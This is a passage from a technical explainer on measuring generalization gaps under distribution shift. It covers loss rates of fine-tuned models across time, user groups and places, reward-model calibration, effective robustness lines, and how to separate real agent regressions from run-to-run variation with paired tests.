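This produced 27 training sets and 192 pairings of a training set with a shifted test set. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B) on each training set, for 81 models in total. They then compared each model with one trained on data from the target period, group or place. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the model with shifted training data lost.

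The four measures of shift were MAUVE, BLEU, perplexity and the Δ-score, which is the probability that a random new prompt is more typical of the training data than a random training prompt is. The Δ-score is 0.5 if the distribution of prompts hasn't changed. Lower values mean a larger shift on every measure except perplexity.

| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity (paper's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
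| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 |

Perplexity barely changes under the first two shifts, and is even slightly lower on prompts from a different user group than on random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that little was hard for them to predict.

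| Shift | Combinations | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's average loss rate of 73% combines a fairly close result for the time shift with two very one-sided results. All four distance measures rate the time shift as larger than the user group shift, but its loss rate is only half as high, so distance does not explain the difference.

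#### Shared months

The time comparison differs from the other two in a way that probably makes its result milder. For user groups and places, the comparison model trains only on the target group or place, and the other model trains on a different one. For time, both models draw on the same early months. If the test month is N and the shifted model's data end at month M, the comparison model's data come from every month up to N. Counting from month 0, the share from months that the shifted model also used is

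(M + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose the test uses month 5 and the shifted model was trained on months 0 to 2. Half of the comparison model's 10,000 training prompts also come from months 0 to 2, and only about 1,700, a sixth, come from month 5. The comparison model therefore has a much smaller advantage than a model trained entirely on the target group would.

One pair of places supports this explanation. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but a loss rate of 77%. The loss rate over time rose with the delay, which fits both explanations, because over a longer delay prompts may drift more and the two models also share less data. Training the comparison model only on the test month would separate the explanations, and the roughly 40,000 prompts in each month are more than enough to do this.

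The two designs apply to different practical situations. A shop that updates its agent would normally add new messages to the old ones, so the time result is a reasonable estimate of how much the shop would gain from the update. The other results are closer to what happens when a shop uses an agent tuned for another shop's customers.

#### Repeated templates

The losses for user groups and places may also be too high because the comparison model may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but describe no step to keep each user's prompts out of both training and test data. The same problem could affect places. Both published examples of Pennsylvania's typical prompts ask for a script about college sports, and one user could have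 written both.

If so, the comparison model benefits from something close to contamination, and the loss rate partly measures how repetitive a group is. Assigning each user entirely to training or to testing would show how much of the loss remains. The place results also include some change of language, because one of the Paris prompts is in French despite the English filter.

### Confidence in near and far tests

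A model that makes more errors after a shift does less harm if its confidence falls too. Calibration is the match between the two: of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, examined calibration in a reward model, which scores a language model's answers and is often used to train it. Given a text and two summaries, the reward model had to pick the summary people preferred. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

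| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries did more damage than translating the text. LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, with a higher probability for larger shifts. With mild changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With severe changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. Translation had a similar effect to a mild change of about 15% of the words.

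Good calibration at the far end doesn't mean the model is useful there. The model's confidence in its preferred summary can't fall below 50%, which is also the accuracy of guessing. A model that can't tell two scrambled summaries apart, and reports 50% confidence every time, therefore has a calibration error of about zero. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that the original preferences may no longer hold once the summaries are nonsense. When they scrambled the source text completely, the model's accuracy dropped less than they expected, probably because it was judging the summaries largely on style, without checking them against the text.

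LeVine and colleagues tested one small model from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment directly. Later work supports their results on near tests better than their results on far tests. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote the inputs of newer reward models without changing which answer was better, and accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. When a model chooses between two answers, confidence as LeVine and colleagues calculate it is always at least 50%, so accuracy below chance implies overconfidence. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also separates changes in prompts from changes in responses, but it measures accuracy rather than confidence.

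Other kinds of model can remain overconfident on distant or difficult data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested reward models that estimate, partway through a math solution, the probability that the final answer will be right. The models overestimated this probability, especially on harder problems from the AIME competition. The true probability can be far below 50%, in which case even an uncertain estimate near 50% is too high.

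*CALIBER* (2026) shows why calibration is hard to interpret when accuracy is very low. It trains language models on math problems to state their confidence and then tests them on other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, every method answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. A model that reported 5% confidence for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a user decide which answers to trust. *CALIBER* therefore also reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

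Recalibration can help under a shift, though its usual guarantees no longer hold. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the language models' token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14 when the calibration and test languages differed. The paper's method reduced the error to 0.08.

### Choosing a near or a far test

A near test works best when it changes one thing that a model may be relying on. Arora and colleagues used film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The topic, length and most of the words stay the same, so a model that fails on the edited reviews probably relies on something other than the opinion, such as the film's genre.

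Such changes are also hard to detect. Perplexity and confidence had AUROC scores of only 53.5 and 63.7 on the edited reviews, and even a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart reached only 77.5. Unseen classes from the same domain are also hard to detect. Liu, Zhan and colleagues set a detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar inputs. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the detector also accepted 59% of unfamiliar banking requests, but only 0.6% of texts from a domain far from film reviews. With the largest model, which has 65 billion parameters, it still accepted 20% of the banking requests. A shop that relies on its agent to pass unusual messages to a person should therefore test it on messages that look almost ordinary.

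Far tests show whether an ability transfers to a very different setting. A low score has more possible causes than on a near test, because several things usually change at once. If the shop tests its agent on Swahili letters from lawyers, with all the tools merged into one, the agent may fail because of the language, the legal terms, the length of the letters or the form of the tool call, or because the letters are harder for anyone to answer. The shop learns a great deal from a single test if the agent does well, but after a poor result it needs nearer tests, such as the same letters in English or the usual messages with merged tools, to find out which change was responsible.

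## Separating the shift from difficulty and general ability

Suppose the shop's classifier, which learned from chat messages, sorts 90% of new chat messages correctly but only 75% of lawyers' letters. The letters may be harder for anyone to sort. The people who labeled them may also have followed different rules, for instance filing every refund request under "complaint" while the chat team filed polite ones under "question". A stronger classifier usually does better than a weaker one on both sets, and the gap between its two scores can be smaller even if it has no special ability to handle new domains.

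Researchers have corrections for difficulty and for general ability, but most of these do nothing about differences in labeling rules.

### A comparison model trained on the new domain

One way to measure difficulty is to train a second model on the new domain and test it there. Calderon and colleagues did this for all their domain shifts and calculated two drops. The source drop is the generalization gap under another name. The target drop uses the second model's score in place of the reference score:

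target drop = score of the target-trained model − shifted score

The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty, which is the reference score minus the target-trained model's score. If a classifier trained on letters gets 80% of letters right, difficulty accounts for ten points of the shop's 15-point drop, and training on the wrong domain accounts for the other five. If it gets 70%, the target drop is −5 points, so the classifier trained on chat messages does better on letters than the one trained on letters.

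The correction can also reveal hidden losses. A model can score higher after moving to an easier domain, yet still do worse than a model trained there. Calderon and colleagues found that such losses were common.

Their results for aspect-based sentiment analysis, which identifies opinions about particular features of a product, show how much the correction can matter. GPT-4 was given four solved examples in its prompt, from either the source or the target domain. Its largest source drop was 28.9 points, but its largest target drop was 6.9, so at least 22 of the 28.9 points came from the difference in difficulty between the domains. For RoBERTa-large, which was fine-tuned, the largest source drop was 35.3 points and the largest target drop was 32.4, so training on the wrong domain substantially lowered its score.

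Across tasks, the difference in difficulty explained 27% to 96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops. Some of this relationship follows from the definition of the source drop, which includes the difference in difficulty.

A target-trained model requires labeled data from the new domain, which a developer may not have. It also learns the new domain's labeling rules, so the target drop includes errors the original model makes by following the old rules. The target drop will also be too large if the target-trained model's training data contain near copies of the test items, as may be the case in LENS, which repeats templates.

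Human performance can serve as the comparison instead. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created the SQuAD Shifts test sets by repeating SQuAD's original procedure with new passages. They tested more than 100 models and answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after practicing on 500.

| Source of passages | Average model drop | Human drop | Difference | Slope |
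|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 1.36 |

Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the models' drop in score, although a passage can be hard for a model but not for a researcher. The last column shows how many points a model's score on the shifted passages tends to rise for each extra point on SQuAD. General ability alone can make a model look more robust, because a model that is ten points better on SQuAD tends to be 13.6 points better on the Amazon passages, which makes its gap 3.6 points smaller.

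### Distance from the usual line

To correct for general ability, researchers first need to know what shifted score is normal for a given reference score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image classifiers of many kinds, tested each on a reference set and a shifted set, and plotted one score against the other. They stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, because scores can't go above 100%. On many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line:

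Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + c

Across 1,060 models, a line relating accuracy on a popular image test to accuracy on one new version of it explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. This pattern doesn't always hold. Among classifiers that got 95% of tissue samples from familiar hospitals right, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

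Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already turned such a line into a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's reference and shifted accuracy, and β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. To complete the calculation, we can assume that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. Accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. Accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

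| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Gap | 5 | 14 |
| Predicted shifted accuracy | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 | −5.8 |

In this case model A does better on both the gap and effective robustness. But two models on the line, with reference scores of 80% and 90%, would have gaps of 13.3 and 8.2 points. Judged by the gap, the stronger model would look more robust, even though both would have zero effective robustness.

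A positive ρ doesn't make a model the better choice, since model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method brings:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f′ is the model with the method and f is the same model without it. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, then, this training put models above the line but made them less accurate.

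### Why one line may not fit language models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend between SQuAD score and score on the other datasets, whatever their architecture. Models that received only a prompt tended to do better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with examples in its prompt by over ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

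The apparent gain in effective robustness from prompting may partly reflect lower SQuAD scores rather than better handling of new text. SQuAD is in-distribution for models fine-tuned on it but not for models given only instructions, so it is not a comparable reference for the two groups. Consistent with this, GPT-style models lost effective robustness as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

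The problem is worse when models have different or undisclosed training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares image models trained on two collections and finds that the choice of reference test can reverse the conclusion about which models are more robust. It therefore uses one reference test for each collection and controls for both scores. Only the developer can build such a test for a chatbot whose training data are secret.

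The relation can also bend or break down. BOSS found straight, bent and V-shaped patterns, which may depend partly on how researchers choose the test. Taori and colleagues examined a test made of images that one model had misclassified. Models weaker than that one scored near chance, while stronger ones improved steeply, which put a sharp bend in the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relation broke down in image data when training labels contained errors and the images contained misleading cues, such as colors that usually matched the label. On satellite photos, stopping training before the model had memorized the errors preserved the relation.

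### Seven other tests of inference

Effective robustness would be most useful if a model that beat expectations on one shifted test also did so on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in natural language inference. They fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets. The models had to answer "Yes" if the first sentence implied the second and "No" otherwise. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

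| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (reference) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of English | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Adversarial, targets known shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Adversarial, made with human feedback | 53.0% | 65.4% |
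| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Adversarial paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OPT 30B looks robust on MNLI, at 86.0%, but does no better than chance on PAWS, at 49.7%. The reference scores of OPT and OLMo2 are just two points apart, but a researcher using only SciTail would rank OPT far above OLMo2, and using only PAWS would reverse the ranking.

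To find out whether results on different tests move together, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through fine-tuning:

1. They recorded its scores on the reference set and all seven shifted sets at several checkpoints.
2. For each shifted set d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the shifted score from the reference score.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint t, which leaves a residual: e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_ref(t)).
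4. They correlated the residuals of each pair of test sets.

The result is a partial correlation, ρ₁₂ = corr(e₁, e₂). Without steps 2 and 3, most tests would appear to agree just because a model's scores tend to rise together as it learns the task. The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many different models.

The partial correlations followed no general pattern. Two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models or differ much between models trained on SNLI and those trained on MNLI. Replacing the flexible curves with straight lines made little difference.

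Some of the sign changes may be noise. OPT 30B scored close to 50% on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, so its residuals there are probably mostly due to chance. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent, and there were only three runs per model. The evidence that one test cannot stand in for the others is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular pair of tests is unrelated.

Labeling rules are another possible cause. Boglioni and colleagues removed all "neutral" pairs because datasets define that label differently. But PAWS labels whether two sentences are paraphrases, and one sentence can imply another without paraphrasing it, so a correct inference could count as an error.

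The study covers only one task and no models above 32 billion parameters, and both model families are now old. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. The results were mostly inconclusive, though they found no sign of outright memorization.

### Tasks that fail on a second try

Part of an agent's apparent loss can come from running the test twice. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 200 tasks. It passes about 160 of them on the first run. If the researcher reruns those 160 without changing anything, about 32 will fail. A researcher who tried a new tool schema only on the tasks the agent had already solved could easily blame the schema for all 32 failures. About 32 of the 40 tasks that failed at first would succeed on a second run, but this researcher never reruns them.

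For N tasks with the same success probability p, the expected numbers of losses and gains are equal:

expected losses = expected gains = N × p × (1 − p)

If an agent has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 200 tasks on every run, then between two runs under the same conditions, on average 32 tasks will change from success to failure and 32 from failure to success. If the agent instead always solves the same 160 tasks and always fails the other 40, no tasks will change. The expected score is 80% in either case, so only repeated runs can show how many new failures are ordinary variation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted new failures among originally correct answers in their interface drift study, so some of those failures may have been ordinary variation.

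#### How much results vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in 60,000 software repair attempts. They tested three open models on 500 tasks, with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times. The highest and lowest scores of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even when the setting was meant to remove randomness. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

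The number of runs each agent needs depends on the standard deviation σ between runs and the difference δ to be detected:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a difference of five points takes two runs, two points takes nine, and one point takes 36. These numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks. More runs don't reduce uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

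Single tool calls can be much more stable. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard ten times on each of three models. At most 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure across runs. They then made harmless changes to the requests, such as removing extra spaces. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average stayed between 80% and 82%, but 2.7% to 4.4% of its results differed between any two versions of the requests.

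Rewording that preserves meaning is a useful control for a schema test because it shows how many results change from wording alone. Chen and colleagues report that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this greatly overstates the difference because they divide the variation of individual results by the variation of whole-run averages.

#### Comparing the same tasks

A paired test uses both losses and gains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed one to check whether a compressed model is worse than the original. It also suits any shift that leaves the tasks the same, such as a translation or an equivalent schema. Each task falls into one of four groups:

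| | Succeeds in the reference test | Fails in the reference test |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the shifted test | d | c (gain) |
| Fails in the shifted test | b (loss) | a |

The gap is (b − c) ÷ N. If the shift has no effect, each task whose result changed is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so b should be distributed like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Testing b against that distribution is a version of McNemar's test (1947).

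Suppose the new schema lowers the agent's chance of success from 80% to 70% on every task. About 48 of the 160 solved tasks now fail, and about 28 of the other 40 succeed. The paired difference is a drop of (48 − 28) ÷ 200, or ten points. Counting only the losses would suggest that the schema broke 30% of the solved tasks. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least 48 losses among the 76 changed outcomes would be about 1.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

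Kübler and colleagues show why the number of changed answers is not enough to tell whether a model has become less accurate. Rerunning the same model on about 25,000 questions, or moving it to other hardware or software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version changed 8.7% of results and was no worse overall, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, which their test clearly detected. The test looks only for losses, but a distribution shift can also raise scores, so a two-sided version is usually more appropriate.

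Pairing helps most when some tasks are consistently easy and others consistently hard, because it removes those differences in difficulty from the comparison. It can't be used to compare chat messages with lawyers' letters, because they don't match one to one.

A researcher who wants to study only solved tasks can select them with one reference run and use a second run as the baseline. In the example, about 32 of the 160 selected tasks fail in the second reference run and 48 fail with the new schema. The difference is 16 tasks, or ten percentage points again.

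Repeating only the reference test saves money but assumes that results on the shifted test vary equally. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running each baseline three times and most modified agents once, on the same assumption. A shift that lowers a task's success rate from 95% to 50% would break this assumption, because the variance p(1 − p) rises from about 0.05 to 0.25. For a large shift, the shifted test needs repeated runs as well.

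### What to report with a gap

A reader needs the following information to interpret a generalization gap.

| Information | What the reader could not rule out without it |
|---|---|
| Both scores, the number of items and the score from guessing | The gap is due to chance, or the model was already guessing |
| How the researchers chose the shifted test, with scores on rejected candidates | They kept only the tests that a model failed |
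| Scores of people, a target-trained model or another suitable comparison | The shifted test is harder for everyone |
| The labeling rules for both sets, with a relabeled sample | The correct answers follow different rules |
| For effective robustness, the models behind the line and how closely they fit it | The baseline does not apply to this model |
| Separate results for several shifted tests | The result is specific to one test |
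| For agents, the harness, the number of runs, and both losses and gains | The change comes from the harness or from ordinary variation |

The amount of computation used in each attempt is also worth reporting. Xu and colleagues found that agents sometimes used much more computation when they succeeded on an altered task. An agent can therefore succeed equally often on the original and altered tasks but cost more to run on the altered ones.
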